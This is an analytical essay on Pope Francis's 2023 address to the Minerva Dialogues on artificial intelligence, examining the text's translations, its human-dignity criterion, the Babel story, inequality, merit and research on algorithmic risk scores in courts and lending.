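# Pope Francis's Address on Artificial Intelligence to the Minerva Dialogues, 27 March 2023

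## The speech and its occasion

On Monday 27 March 2023, Pope Francis, who led the Catholic Church from 2013 until his death in April 2025, gave a speech on artificial intelligence in the Consistory Hall of the Apostolic Palace at the Vatican. His listeners had come to Rome for the Minerva Dialogues, a yearly closed meeting where technology experts and Church representatives discuss digital technology and AI. In the official English text, *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Minerva Dialogues"* (2023), which is about 1,400 words long, Francis told them that AI could contribute to humanity's future, but only if its developers act ethically and responsibly. He asked them to judge new technologies by what they do for human dignity, which in Catholic teaching is the worth every person has simply by being a person, regardless of ability, achievement or conduct.

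The audience was a routine appointment for the Pope. The Holy See Press Office's *Audiences* (2023) lists seven appointments for that morning, with the Minerva group sixth, between bishops from Calabria and seminarians from the same region.

### The Minerva Dialogues

The meetings are named after Santa Maria sopra Minerva, a thirteenth-century church in central Rome with a Dominican convent beside it. Bishop Paul Tighe, an Irish Vatican official who attended the first meeting, told The Irish Times (*The Irish Priest Behind The Scenes Of The Vatican's Work*) that it brought together a group of Silicon Valley executives and senior Catholic officials in the Dominicans' library in 2016. The Atlantic also gives 2016, and the date fits what Tighe told the ethicist Brian Green in December 2021, that the conversations had been going on for about six years (*The Vatican and Artificial Intelligence*,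 2022).

Accounts differ on who started the Minerva Dialogues, but the central figure is Éric Salobir, a French Dominican priest and former investment banker. According to his biography, AI for Good's *Commissioner — Father Eric Salobir*, he founded OPTIC, a research network on technology and ethics, in 2012. In the Irish Times account, executives including Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and an early investor in OpenAI, approached Salobir at a Californian conference in 2016 and asked how to contact the Vatican, because they wanted to warn it of what was coming. In The Atlantic's account, Salobir turned up on Hoffman's doorstep. Cassini (2018), in *Frère Eric Salobir, le prêtre qui connecte le pape*, a profile for Le Monde, dates a long breakfast between the two men in Palo Alto to about 2013. They therefore knew each other before the conference, and both stories can be true. The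 Atlantic's wording, that Salobir "helped found" the Dialogues, is probably safer than calling him the sole founder.

The group has no website and works under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. *The Catholic Church wants to have a say*, a Religion News Service report published by Christian Today, says the rule protects people who would rather not tie their companies to the Catholic brand. Salobir gave Cassini a different reason, that debates have to happen quietly to be effective.

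Some names are nevertheless public. Religion News Service listed Hoffman, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, James Manyika, formerly of the McKinsey Global Institute, and Maurice Lévy of the advertising group Publicis. The Irish Times added Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. These reports do not establish who was in the Consistory Hall on 27 March 2023. Francis mentioned only professions: scientists, engineers, business leaders, lawyers and philosophers on one side, and Vatican officials, theologians and ethicists on the other.

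The Dicastery for Culture and Education, a department of the Vatican's central administration comparable to a ministry, promotes the meeting. Francis created it in 2022 by merging the Vatican's culture council with its education department. Tighe came from the culture council and became the dicastery's second in command. He was by then the main go-between for the Vatican and Silicon Valley, mostly, he says, because he is a native English speaker. He told Green that Vatican staff first took AI seriously because of the Dialogues.

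Participants have publicly described a little of what was discussed. The early conversations dealt with the promise of digitisation, then with political polarisation, and only later with AI, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal for a June 2025 article that also ran as Fox Business' *Pope Leo*. Tighe remembers thinking, during a session on AI diagnosis and individual treatment plans, that such tools would widen the gap between patients unless unequal healthcare was fixed first. Hoffman remembers asking whether AI might one day sentence criminals more fairly than human judges, until a Catholic participant asked whether people have a right to be judged by other people. Neither man dated his memory, but inequality and judgement by machine were the two worries Francis discussed most in 2023, and it seems likely that he was addressing people who had already argued about them.

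Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI, took part in the dialogues in October 2025. Her sympathetic account, *The Vatican's Voice of Reason on AI* (2025), written straight afterwards, credited the Holy See with nearly ten years of coherent dialogue on a subject that tends to push people into binary positions. The Wall Street Journal, which interviewed nearly 30 executives, clergymen and others, was less sympathetic. It reported that technology companies hoped to win over a moral authority and perhaps to steer its influence on governments. Some of their chief executives wanted to avoid the binding international treaty on AI that the Vatican was pressing for. In the 2023 speech, Francis welcomed the efforts of international organisations to regulate these technologies, a remark that might pass as a courtesy but seems more pointed given this disagreement.

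### March 2023

OpenAI had launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about four months before the speech, and released its successor model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. In an open letter dated 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The press reported on the letter only in the days after the pope's speech.

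Francis had meanwhile become the subject of one of the first AI fakes to go viral, a picture of him in a white puffer jacket supposedly by the fashion house Balenciaga. Many people believed it was real. The picture's maker had used the image generator Midjourney, according to Hetzner's *What is Midjourney?* (2023). Snopes dates the image's spread to 25 March, the Saturday before the speech. Headline writers linked the fake to the speech, as in Aleteia's *Pope Francis calls for ethical AI use, days after viral fake pic* (2023).

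The timing was a coincidence, though. The Dialogues meet every year, and Francis mentioned neither the picture nor ChatGPT nor any other system that generates text or images. The algorithms he described process records of people's characteristics and past behaviour, as software used by banks and courts had done for years. But the speech found an audience because of that month's news. Three weeks later Tridente (2023), in *Artificial intelligence*, presented it to Catholic readers as guidance on a subject that had "hypnotized" the world since ChatGPT appeared.

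### What Francis had said before, and on what authority

Tighe recalls that Francis sent for him in about 2018. Some business people had told the pope that the Church needed to think about AI more deliberately, and Francis, who was no technologist, asked Tighe to develop his contacts. Public statements followed:

- In September 2019 Francis addressed "The Common Good in the Digital Age", a seminar that two Vatican departments had organised, and warned that misused AI could lead to "barbarism", as Fortune (2019) reported.
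- In February 2020, in a message to the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics body, he offered the principles of Catholic social teaching as a basis for ethical standards in technology; The Catholic Spirit's *Humanity, ethics must be at center of AI technology, pope says* quotes his list of them, which begins with the dignity of the person.
- On 10 January 2023 he received Jewish and Muslim leaders who were joining the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a set of voluntary principles that Microsoft and IBM had signed at the Academy's 2020 meeting, and told them that nobody should leave a decision about a human being's life and fate to an algorithm, giving asylum claims as his example.

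Catholic social teaching is the Church's body of teaching on economic, political and social life, developed since 1891 and set out mainly in encyclicals, which are formal teaching letters from popes. In the Minerva speech, Francis cited two of his own: *Laudato Si'* (2015), on the care of the natural world, four times, and *Fratelli Tutti* (2020), on human fraternity, three times. He took from *Laudato Si'* both his praise of technology and his main complaint, that human responsibility has not grown along with technical power. He took from *Fratelli Tutti* an account of how people who disagree might still reach common standards. Tighe had singled out that part of *Fratelli Tutti* in his interview with Green, explaining that people need to seek consensus to find the truth, but that their agreeing on something does not make it true. The only other papal texts Francis cited were also his own,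 a video message to a TED conference and a talk to workers in Genoa, both from 2017.

The Second Vatican Council, the assembly of the world's Catholic bishops that met from 1962 to 1965, told Catholics to judge a pope's teaching by the kind of document it appears in, how often he repeats it and how he phrases it. By the first measure the Minerva speech ranks low, since an address to a visiting group has much less authority than an encyclical. It defined no doctrine, made no Church law and placed no obligation on the technologists in the room, some of whom were not believers. Where Francis quoted his encyclicals, he was restating teaching of higher authority. His paragraph on algorithms, later the most quoted part of the speech, contains no citations, so in March 2023 its authority came only from the occasion and from similar remarks, such as those he made in January.

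### The text

Francis opened with thanks for the dialogue, which he called a path to peace between believers and nonbelievers. He praised technology for its advances in medicine, engineering and communications and treated it as evidence of human creativity, through which people share in God's creative work. He then discussed the promise of AI and the condition on it, and named inclusion, transparency, security, equity, privacy and reliability as values on which he saw a consensus emerging. He still expected agreement to be hard in a polarised world with many philosophies and religions, and proposed the dignity of the person as the starting value and the key criterion for new technologies. In the second half he raised his worries, first about inequality, then about the belief that the rich deserve their wealth and the poor their poverty, and then about algorithms that judge people by their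 past. He closed with the Tower of Babel, the story in Genesis of a people with one language who tried to build a tower to heaven until God confused their speech and scattered them.

The press office published the speech the same day in a bulletin, *Udienza ai partecipanti all'Incontro "Minerva Dialogues"* (2023), with the Italian marked as the original and an English translation after it. The Vatican's website has the same Italian and English wording. Both English versions mistakenly cite Genesis 11:19, a verse about Peleg's lifespan, for the Babel story, which is in verses 1 to 9. The important differences are between the English and the Italian, which the website publishes as *Discorso del Santo Padre Francesco ai partecipanti all'incontro dei "Minerva Dialogues"* (2023).

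| Passage | Italian, translated literally | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| The test for technologies | they help to "manifest" human dignity | they "help respect that dignity" |
| Inequality | the data so far "seem to suggest" that it has grown | the evidence "suggests" that it has grown |
| A person's fundamental value | "a set of data" cannot measure it | "data alone" cannot measure it |
| Babel | a "myth" | a "story" |

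The difference in the third row matters most. In Italian, Francis ruled out measuring a person's worth by data. The word "alone" in the English version leaves open the possibility that data might measure part of it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nothing can add to or reduce a person's dignity. The Italian is more cautious than the English about inequality.

Francis seems to have put his script down halfway through the Babel passage. In the measured style of the rest of the address, he first said that the story warns against the presumption of trying to seize the values that safeguard human dignity, not against scientific ambition, as people often think. Then his sentences shorten as he describes the hard work of making a brick from mud and straw and firing it. He said that everyone lamented when a brick fell from the tower, but "no one said anything" when a worker fell. This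 scene comes from later Jewish tradition, notably the *Pirke de-Rabbi Eliezer*, a retelling of biblical history from about the eighth century, and does not appear in Genesis. The Italian text is looser still, with a sentence that trails off in an ellipsis and a "può darsi" ("maybe") between dashes.

The press office probably handed out a prepared text and replaced it after Francis departed from it. The reference codes under both language versions in the bulletin end in ".02", which looks like the mark of a second issue. Rome Reports, a news agency that covers the Vatican, also quoted Francis as saying "I would therefore encourage you" where the official English has "I encourage you". These are small clues, and the press office did not mark any additions, so this is a guess.

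The passage ends with an unusual reading of the Babel story. In Genesis, God confuses the builders' language to stop them, but Francis called the new languages "a new possibility" and said the danger lay in "imposed uniformity". This reading may come from a comparison that Salobir recalled in the Wall Street Journal article. At a meeting with technology leaders, which Salobir did not date, Francis compared Babel's single language to AI's dependence on web content in a handful of languages, chiefly English. The published speech keeps the defence of many languages but omits the point about AI that would have explained it.

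## Human dignity as the test, and the duty of developers

### The condition on developers

In the first half of the speech, Francis argued that AI and machine learning have the potential to contribute to humanity's future, because technology has brought benefits in the past and has a place in God's creative work. He told his audience that this will happen "only if" developers show "a constant and consistent commitment" to act ethically and responsibly.

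Francis claimed only that AI has the potential to do good, and the good that technology has done in medicine does not prove that AI will do the same. His religious point is stronger. If invention is part of what God calls people to do, Catholics have no reason to treat AI as suspect in itself, and inventors have a duty from the start.

Francis's "only if" means that the good won't come unless developers behave ethically, but he didn't promise that it will come if they do. A conscientious team can still train a diagnostic tool on faulty records. Francis (2020) had already warned in *Fratelli Tutti* that good intentions are not enough when other people's welfare is at stake, and a later Vatican text applied the point to AI developers.

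Read literally, the condition is too strong, because a company that cares only about profit can still make a translation app that helps a refugee talk to a doctor. Francis presumably meant AI's contribution as a whole, a claim that is more plausible but harder to check. The condition is also narrow, because it covers only the people who develop AI. A hospital that buys a system, or a bank that chooses the cut-off for a loan, decides much of how the software affects people. The Vatican's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) puts the duty on those who deploy AI as well as those who design it.

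Francis did not name anyone to check whether developers keep their commitment. He welcomed the regulatory efforts of international organisations without saying which ones he meant, and later raised the accountability of companies only as a question. Voluntary ethics charters had already faced this problem. Fortune (2020) expected critics to find the Rome Call vague, impractical and lacking in enforcement mechanisms. A developer could agree with everything in Francis's speech without changing how they work, though it would be unfair to expect an enforcement scheme in a short speech to guests.

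### Six agreed values

Francis was pleased that "a consensus has emerged" on six values for the development of AI, but he listed them without defining them. The Rome Call has a very similar list with short definitions, so it is the best guide to what he meant. The last column below gives an example of what each value might require in practice.

| Value in the speech | Nearest principle in the Rome Call | What a developer might have to do |
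|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Everyone's needs count, so that everyone can benefit | Test the product with people of different languages, ages and disabilities |
| Transparency | Systems must in principle be explainable | Tell people which criteria led to a decision about them |
| Security | Systems must work securely | Protect the software and its data from theft and tampering |
| Equity | Impartiality: no creating bias or acting on it | Compare error rates between groups and correct the gaps |
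| Privacy | Systems must respect users' privacy | Collect only the data the product needs, with people's knowledge |
| Reliability | Systems must be able to work reliably | Show that the product works as well in use as it did in tests |

The speech mentions transparency once and does not explain it. The Vatican had gone further in 2020, when the Rome Call proposed a "duty of explanation" that would let people learn the logic, purpose and objectives of decision-making algorithms. Francis did not say who should receive an explanation or how much it should contain. A technical report for engineers and a plain reason for a rejected loan applicant are both forms of transparency, but the applicant can use only the plain reason.

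The speech's list also lacks the Rome Call's principle of responsibility, which the Rome Call website calls accountability. Under this principle, someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does. Francis may have thought he had covered it a few lines earlier, when he spoke of the developers' commitment, but a commitment to behave well does not oblige developers to answer for the result.

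The extent of the consensus is also doubtful. Fortune pointed out at the time that Facebook, Google and Amazon were not among the Rome Call's first signatories. Francis himself said that reaching a consensus "in these areas" would be "no easy task", which is odd because he had just announced one. He probably meant that people agree on the words but not on what the words require. The values can also conflict, and the list doesn't rank them. To find out whether medical software makes more mistakes with disabled patients, a developer has to know which patients are disabled, but privacy is a reason not to collect that information. A bank that explains exactly how it detects fraud helps fraudsters as well as honest customers.

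### The dignity criterion

Francis made human dignity the "key criterion" for judging new technologies. He said they "will prove ethically sound to the extent that they help respect that dignity and ...".

In Catholic teaching, everyone has full dignity, so it can't increase. A woman with severe dementia has as much of it as a head of state, but her circumstances may give her far less chance to live in a way that reflects it. Technology can change that. A screen reader that lets a blind man apply for jobs increases the expression of his dignity, while a chatbot that tricks him into signing a contract fails to respect it.

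The phrase "to the extent that" makes ethical soundness a matter of degree. Francis set no threshold below which a developer should abandon a product, and he gave no rule for trade-offs between two groups of people or within one person's life. For example, a bathroom camera may allow an old man to keep living at home, but it also films him undressed. The Italian original is looser still because it uses "manifest" instead of "help respect", and "respect" is the only word in the criterion that suggests an absolute limit.

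Francis did draw such a line in *Fratelli Tutti*, where he wrote that no particular situation authorises anyone to act against human dignity. The criterion therefore treats as a matter of degree something he otherwise treated as absolute, and the two approaches can lead to different conclusions in a hard case.

Suppose a hospital has ten intensive-care beds and twenty patients who need one. If doctors admit patients in order of arrival, six of the ten will survive. If they follow software that ranks patients by their predicted chance of survival, eight will. But the software ranks disabled patients lower, so most of them don't get a bed.

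*Dignity as recognition respect* (Ryan, 2026), a paper on court rulings about dying infants, distinguishes three ways to use the idea of dignity, which lead to different verdicts here. People who treat dignity as one factor among others would weigh the two extra survivors against the wrong done to the disabled patients, and would probably approve the software. This approach fits the wording "to the extent that", but it looks very much like the "calculus of benefits and burdens" that Francis condemned in *Fratelli Tutti*.

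Others treat dignity as a constraint that no number of saved lives can override. Aleteia's (2020) list of what *Fratelli Tutti* teaches about dignity includes the point that people have it regardless of age or disability. On this view, the hospital must reject any software that marks patients down for being disabled, or that counts a year of a disabled person's life as worth less. But a patient may also rank low because lung disease makes treatment likely to fail, and equal dignity doesn't obviously give everyone an equal claim to a bed. The low rank may also come from records of years when hospitals gave disabled people worse care and more of them died as a result, in which case the software's forecast would repeat that injustice.

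Ryan's own view is that treating patients with dignity means deliberating properly about them, which includes giving due weight to their vulnerability, their potential to benefit and the fair distribution of resources. By this standard, doctors who follow the ranking without looking at the patient do wrong even when the ranking is accurate. Doctors could still deny a disabled patient a bed after deliberating properly.

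The constraint fits the rest of Francis's teaching best and is of some use to developers. It obliges them to find out why disabled patients rank lower and to remove any cause that amounts to a judgement on the worth of their lives. If a real difference in survival remains, and ignoring it would lead to more deaths, the criterion does not settle what they should do.

### Is dignity too vague?

The best-known attack on the concept of dignity came in 2003, when the American bioethicist Ruth Macklin wrote in the British Medical Journal that it was useless in medical ethics. She argued that the word either restates more precise ideas, such as respect for persons and their autonomy, or serves as a slogan, and that ethicists could drop it without losing anything. If she was right, Francis gave developers a vaguer version of a rule they already had.

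There is plenty of evidence on Macklin's side. In *Dignity*, a 2010 reply to Macklin, Killmister concedes that campaigners for and against euthanasia both appeal to dignity. Ryan discusses rulings in which British courts allowed doctors to withdraw life support from three infants with devastating brain damage, Charlie Gard, Alfie Evans and Isaiah Haastrup, so that the children could die with dignity. But Ryan argues that, on the usual theories, the infants either lacked the features that give a person dignity or had features that further treatment did not threaten.

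Killmister answers that the word has several meanings, which people need to separate. She starts from four that the philosopher Doris Schroeder had identified: the inalienable worth that Kant attributed to rational beings, the dignity of high rank, the dignity of proper bearing, and the dignity that people earn by virtue. Killmister sets rank aside and merges the last two into the dignity of living by one's own standards. She argues that neither remaining meaning works alone. If dignity is inalienable, even torture can't take it away, and the concept gives doctors little guidance. If dignity means living by one's own standards, torture can destroy it, but some people never had it. She therefore defines dignity as an inherent capacity to uphold one's principles. People always keep this capacity, but pain or humiliation can stop them from using it.

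Francis's criterion likewise treats dignity as something nobody can lose, but whose expression others can help or hinder. This answers the objection that inalienable dignity leaves nothing to protect. But he could not have accepted Killmister's definition, which, as Ryan reads it, excludes people who cannot reason about principles, including the three infants. Catholic teaching bases dignity on being human, not on any ability. *Human dignity and ontological foundations* defends this position against Macklin with arguments from the tradition of Thomas Aquinas.

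Hofmann (2020), in *The death of dignity is greatly exaggerated*, reviewed the replies to Macklin and found that the vagueness of "dignity" can be useful in ethics. He added that people use "autonomy" and "respect for persons" just as vaguely. This is a fair answer to someone who wants to replace "dignity" with those terms, but it gives little help to an engineer who must choose between two ranking formulas.

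The triage case suggests that Macklin was partly right. An unconscious patient can't make choices, so a rule about respecting her autonomy gives the software's designers little guidance, but her dignity still rules out counting her life as worth less. The concept of dignity therefore adds something, though it settles much less than the phrase "key criterion" suggests. The Vatican evidently thought the concept needed explaining, because a year after the speech it published *Dignitas Infinita* (2024), a declaration on human dignity that set out to clear up "frequent misconceptions" about it.

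### Must one believe in God to accept it?

Another objection is that dignity is a religious idea presented as a secular one. According to *Slaying the Swiss Unicorn of Animal Dignity*, religious people often use the word to defend theological positions without giving theological arguments. Some of Francis's listeners were not believers and could reasonably ask why they should accept his criterion.

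His answer is in paragraphs 212 and 213 of *Fratelli Tutti*, which he cited at this point in the speech. Francis argued there that no society can survive without certain rules, and that this is a sign that the rules are good in themselves. People discover these rules through reflection, experience and dialogue rather than create them by agreement. They can also discover in this way that every human being is worth more than any object or circumstance. Francis introduced God into the argument only in paragraph 214, where he suggested that agnostics may find human nature a sufficient foundation for ethics, while believers hold that God created human nature.

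The weak point is the move from what a society needs to what is good in itself, since a rule might be indispensable and still be only useful. It also isn't clear that societies need to recognise equal dignity, because slave-owning societies lasted for centuries. But a non-believer can accept the criterion without this argument. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights affirms equal dignity in its first article without mentioning God, and the Rome Call uses the same words. That may well be enough for people who only want to agree on how to build software.

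Francis did not think agreement was enough to secure human dignity. He feared that rulers could abolish human rights once they had the consent of "an apathetic or intimidated population", and that an agreement between nations would be no safer. If dignity rests only on agreement, people can withdraw the agreement. This is a good reason to hope that dignity has a firmer basis, though it doesn't show that one exists.

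### Dialogue and the Tower of Babel

These views explain why the speech emphasizes dialogue so much. If moral truths exist for people to discover, a majority vote or a bargain between interested parties won't reliably find them. Francis said that true consensus can come only from an inclusive dialogue in which people "seek the truth together". His reason, given earlier in *Fratelli Tutti*, was that other people's experience gives them something to contribute, and that a debate which excludes nobody and conceals nothing helps everyone understand better. For example, disabled patients may notice faults in triage software that neither its programmers nor a bishop would see.

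He also said that such dialogue is possible if people share the conviction that human nature and society have "certain basic structures". Someone who thinks that morality is only convention doesn't share that conviction, so the dialogue is less inclusive than it sounds. Francis could reply that anyone who searches for a truth supposes there is one to find. That might persuade a doubter, but it is unlikely to persuade a convinced relativist.

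The setting was also awkward, because Francis had written in *Fratelli Tutti* that encounter can't take place only between people with economic, political or academic power, and the closed Minerva Dialogues come close to that description. He praised the participants for their commitment to an inclusive global discussion, and perhaps he saw their meeting only as a contribution to it.

At the end of the speech, Francis returned to the theme of dialogue through the story of the Tower of Babel. He showed how the builders' presumption led to injustice by telling of the fallen brick and the fallen worker, a story from chapter 24 of the *Pirke de-Rabbi Eliezer*. The Polish Council of Christians and Jews' *A Jewish Reading of Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) quotes the passage in its discussion of the encyclical by Francis's successor, Leo XIV, which also draws on Babel. In the Jewish text, the labourers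 carry bricks up a ramp on the tower's east side and come down another on the west. When a man falls to his death they pay no attention, but when a brick falls they sit down and weep, asking when another will replace it. In the Hebrew text of Sefaria's *Pirkei D’Rabbi Eliezer, Horev 24*, Abraham then passes by and curses the builders in God's name.

In *Legends of the Jews*, a modern collection by Louis Ginzberg excerpted in the online library Sefaria, the brick matters so much because the tower is so high that replacing one takes a year. Francis gave a different reason, the labour of making a brick from mud and straw. The Bible mentions straw in its account of the Israelite slaves making bricks in Egypt, but not in the Genesis story of Babel.

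Francis had told the story of the brick as early as May 2013, two months after his election, when he remarked to a crowd in St Peter's Square that it was his third time that week. He compared the brick to bank investments, because even a slight fall in them is treated as a tragedy while people die of hunger unnoticed. In the text published by Communion and Liberation, *Pentecost Vigil with the Movements, New Communities, Associations and Lay Groups* (2013), he credits the story to "a 12th-century rabbi", so he either misdated the *Pirke de-Rabbi Eliezer* or knew the tale from a medieval retelling. In 2023 he mentioned no rabbi, and listeners could easily have thought the scene was biblical.

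He also left them to apply it to AI. Jules Polonetsky and Omer Tene, writing in Tech Policy Press in 2026, take it as a warning about treating people as objects for the sake of a higher goal, which is close to the dignity criterion. The builders value everything by what it adds to the tower, so they value a worker less than a brick.

Francis defended the new languages at Babel, arguing that people learn from those who differ from them and that imposed uniformity "does not allow for growth". In a morning homily, *Stones and bricks* (Francis, 2014), he had treated Babel's many languages as a symbol of disunity, the opposite of the Church. But he also said in that homily that the Holy Spirit creates unity among different nations and cultures, so his view changed less than it seems. In *Fratelli Tutti*, he compares this unity to a polyhedron, a solid whose many different sides form one shape.

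The fallen worker and the new languages seem to be separate lessons in the speech. Maller connects them through the bricks in a blog post for The Times of Israel. Stones differ in shape and colour, but the builders wanted identical bricks as a symbol of conformity. He sees the same disregard for the individual in their failure to mourn the dead worker.

Francis can warn against uniformity and still want everyone to adopt the same criterion, because in *Fratelli Tutti* he had allowed that people can put universal moral principles into practice through different rules. Two countries could agree on human dignity and still regulate triage software differently, with one letting doctors rank patients by their chance of survival and the other requiring a lottery.

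## Inequality, merit and judgement by algorithm

### Has digital technology increased inequality?

Francis opened the second half of the speech by saying that the evidence so far suggests digital technologies have increased inequality, both in wealth and in "access to political and social influence", though he cited no study.

Some of the best evidence on the other side comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, which let them compare agents with and without it. The assistant suggested replies during chats with customers and raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15% on average. The gain was 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents. With the assistant, agents who had two months' experience did as well as agents who had more than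 six months' experience but no assistant. The most skilled agents worked slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, similarly found that weaker agents gained most and that customer ratings fell for the top fifth of agents.

These results are about performance, though, and Francis was talking about wealth and power. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or hiring. They point out that companies might respond by hiring more novices, or by developing systems that replace them. They also recall that earlier computers reduced demand for routine work such as bookkeeping and data entry, lowered wages in those jobs and raised demand for programmers and analysts. This contributed to wider wage inequality in the United States. That history is fair support for Francis,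 who was speaking about digital technologies in general and about the past.

In December 2025 the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) warned that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* reports that two in three people in some rich countries already use AI tools, compared with only about 5% in many low-income ones. Philip Schellekens, UNDP's chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, described the danger as a reversal after 50 years of convergence between countries. Khaleej Times' *AI could increase divide between rich and poor countries, UN report warns* (2025) adds that UNDP gives technology some of the credit for that convergence. If digital technology deserves some of that credit, Francis was wrong about the gap between countries up to 2023, though AI may yet widen it.

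The customer support studies and UNDP's warning are compatible. An AI assistant can help a novice in Manila perform closer to the level of the best agent in her office, while people without a reliable internet connection fall further behind both.

None of this research measures political and social influence, and Francis gave no example of what he meant. A market trader with a phone can now reach an audience that only newspapers used to reach, but the company that owns the platform decides how many people see her posts. Technology has probably let more people speak in public while giving a few companies more control over who hears them, so it is hard to say whether influence has become more or less unequal.

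### Merit and blame

Francis asked whether growing inequality could weaken people's sense of solidarity, and his remarks on merit explain how it might. The Italian news agency ANSA led its report that day, *Meritocracy shouldn't worsen inequality says pope* (2023), with his remarks on merit.

Francis granted that there is "a sound basis" for rewarding merit and effort, but he criticised a "false understanding of meritocracy". People start life with different amounts of money, schooling and social connections, and these help determine who ends up rich. Someone who forgets this will think that the rich few have earned their wealth and that the many poor are to blame for their poverty. If the poor are to blame, Francis said, "the rich are exempted from doing anything about it".

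The last step, from blaming the poor to owing them nothing, doesn't follow. Doctors treat smokers for lung cancer, and a rich man may owe help to a neighbour who gambled away his savings. Francis would surely have agreed, since in Catholic teaching nothing a person does can reduce his dignity. He was probably describing an excuse that rich people make, and the description is plausible. But he answered the excuse only by pointing to unequal starting points, which makes it sound as if the rich must help the poor because the poor are innocent. His own idea of dignity supports a stronger answer, that the rich must help even those who are to blame.

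He also didn't explain what merit has to do with technology, but lending offers one connection. Suppose two women lose their jobs at 24. One woman's parents pay her rent until she finds work, while the other woman misses three payments. Five years later both apply for a loan, and the bank's software gives the second woman a worse score because of those missed payments. The records are accurate, and the software's prediction of who is more likely to repay may be right. But the score treats a difference between their parents as a difference between the women, which is the mistake Francis had just described.

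### Two arguments about algorithms

Francis then urged caution about delegating judgements to algorithms that process data on a person's "makeup and prior behaviour". His phrase "social and economic decision-making" suggests loans, jobs and welfare benefits more than trials, but most of the research concerns courts. His reasons for caution were bad data and the hope that people can change.

To see the difference, consider a court that uses a risk score, a number computed from a person's data to predict conduct such as reoffending or failing to repay a loan. Suppose that, of 100 people rated high-risk, 60 reoffend and 40 do not.

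Francis argues that companies and governments often collect data "surreptitiously" and that prejudice can contaminate it. If police patrol one neighbourhood more than another, its residents will have more arrests on their records for the same behaviour, and some will be placed in the high-risk group for that reason alone. Uneven policing can also distort tests of a risk score's accuracy. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, that studies usually check predictions against new arrests or convictions, although many crimes go unreported. They have more confidence in studies of missed court dates, which depend less on the police.

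Better data could answer much of this argument. A legislature can forbid secret collection, and developers can drop records that reflect policing more than conduct. Suppose they do, and the improved score still classes 100 people as high-risk, giving each a 60% chance of reoffending. Suppose also that the score is accurate, and 60 of them reoffend.

Even then, one complaint about fairness would remain. The table below, again with invented numbers, compares 200 defendants from a poor district with 200 from a rich one. In each district, 60% of the people rated high-risk reoffend, as do 20% of those rated low-risk, so the score is equally reliable in both.

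| | Poor district | Rich district |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high-risk | 100, of whom 60 reoffend | 50, of whom 30 reoffend |
| Rated low-risk | 100, of whom 20 reoffend | 150, of whom 30 reoffend |
| People who do not reoffend | 120 | 140 |
| Share of those people whom the score rated high-risk | 40 of 120 (33%) | 20 of 140 (14%) |

A person from the poor district who will never reoffend is more than twice as likely to get the high-risk label. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that, except in very unusual cases, a score cannot meet both standards of fairness when two groups reoffend at different rates. More accurate records won't help, because the rates really differ. If they differ because one district has worse schools and fewer jobs, the score passes on the unequal starting points that Francis described in his remarks on merit.

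Francis said that nobody should use a person's past behaviour to deny him "the opportunity to change, grow and contribute to society". This argument about hope doesn't depend on errors. A court that jails all 100 people denies that opportunity to the 40 who would have taken it, and it can't know in advance which 40 they are.

The argument also covers the other 60. Whether they reoffend may depend partly on what the court does with them. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triage Score* that an ordinary risk score estimates what a person will do if nobody intervenes, but not how he would respond if somebody did. They divide defendants into four groups: those who would stay out of trouble with or without cash bail, those whom bail would stop from offending, those whom it would push into offending, and those who would offend either way. They call the last group "hopeless", a word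 Francis would hardly have accepted. The word refers only to bail, however, and a job or drug treatment might succeed where bail fails.

Francis didn't mention that acting on the hope that people can change may harm others. If the court frees all 100 people, 60 of them will commit new offences, and those offences may have victims. The court can consider this risk without contradicting him, because he objected to using the past to deny people a chance, not to every use of it. A judge can order supervision and review it after six months. A bank can lend a small sum first and a larger one once the customer has repaid it. Both decisions rely on the person's record but still let them show that they have changed, whereas a score that permanently excludes someone denies them that chance, however accurate it is.

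### Do human judges do better?

The strongest reply to Francis is that human judges also rely on the past, and may do so less accurately and less fairly than software. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) made the classic case for this reply in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, using bail decisions in New York City, where judges must predict what defendants will do if released. Researchers can't observe what jailed defendants would have done, but the city assigned cases to judges at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. Kleinberg and colleagues could therefore use the defendants released by lenient judges to estimate what similar defendants jailed by strict judges would have done if released.

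In simulations, an algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly meant failing to appear in court. The algorithm could achieve such gains while reducing racial disparities. The judges in the study released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. They gave too much weight to the current charge, and tended to release high-risk defendants whose latest offence was minor.

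Newer research gives more reason to doubt judges' consistency. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The study set aside the decisions that no simple rule could explain, which made up between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's cases. For 17 of the magistrates, short rules based on factors such as age, pending cases and earlier bail revocations reproduced at least 85% of the rest. However, the magistrates refused release on a personal bond in 82.5% of all cases, so always predicting a refusal would also be right most of the time. Across similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time, which is close to chance. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger.

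However, judges' inconsistency doesn't prove that the scores courts actually use are better. Many American courts use the Public Safety Assessment, which predicts misconduct from a defendant's age and eight facts about his criminal history. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge was randomly shown or not shown the assessment's recommendation in each of 1,891 cases. In the interim data, seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate. Following it automatically would have led to more errors, particularly more cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble.

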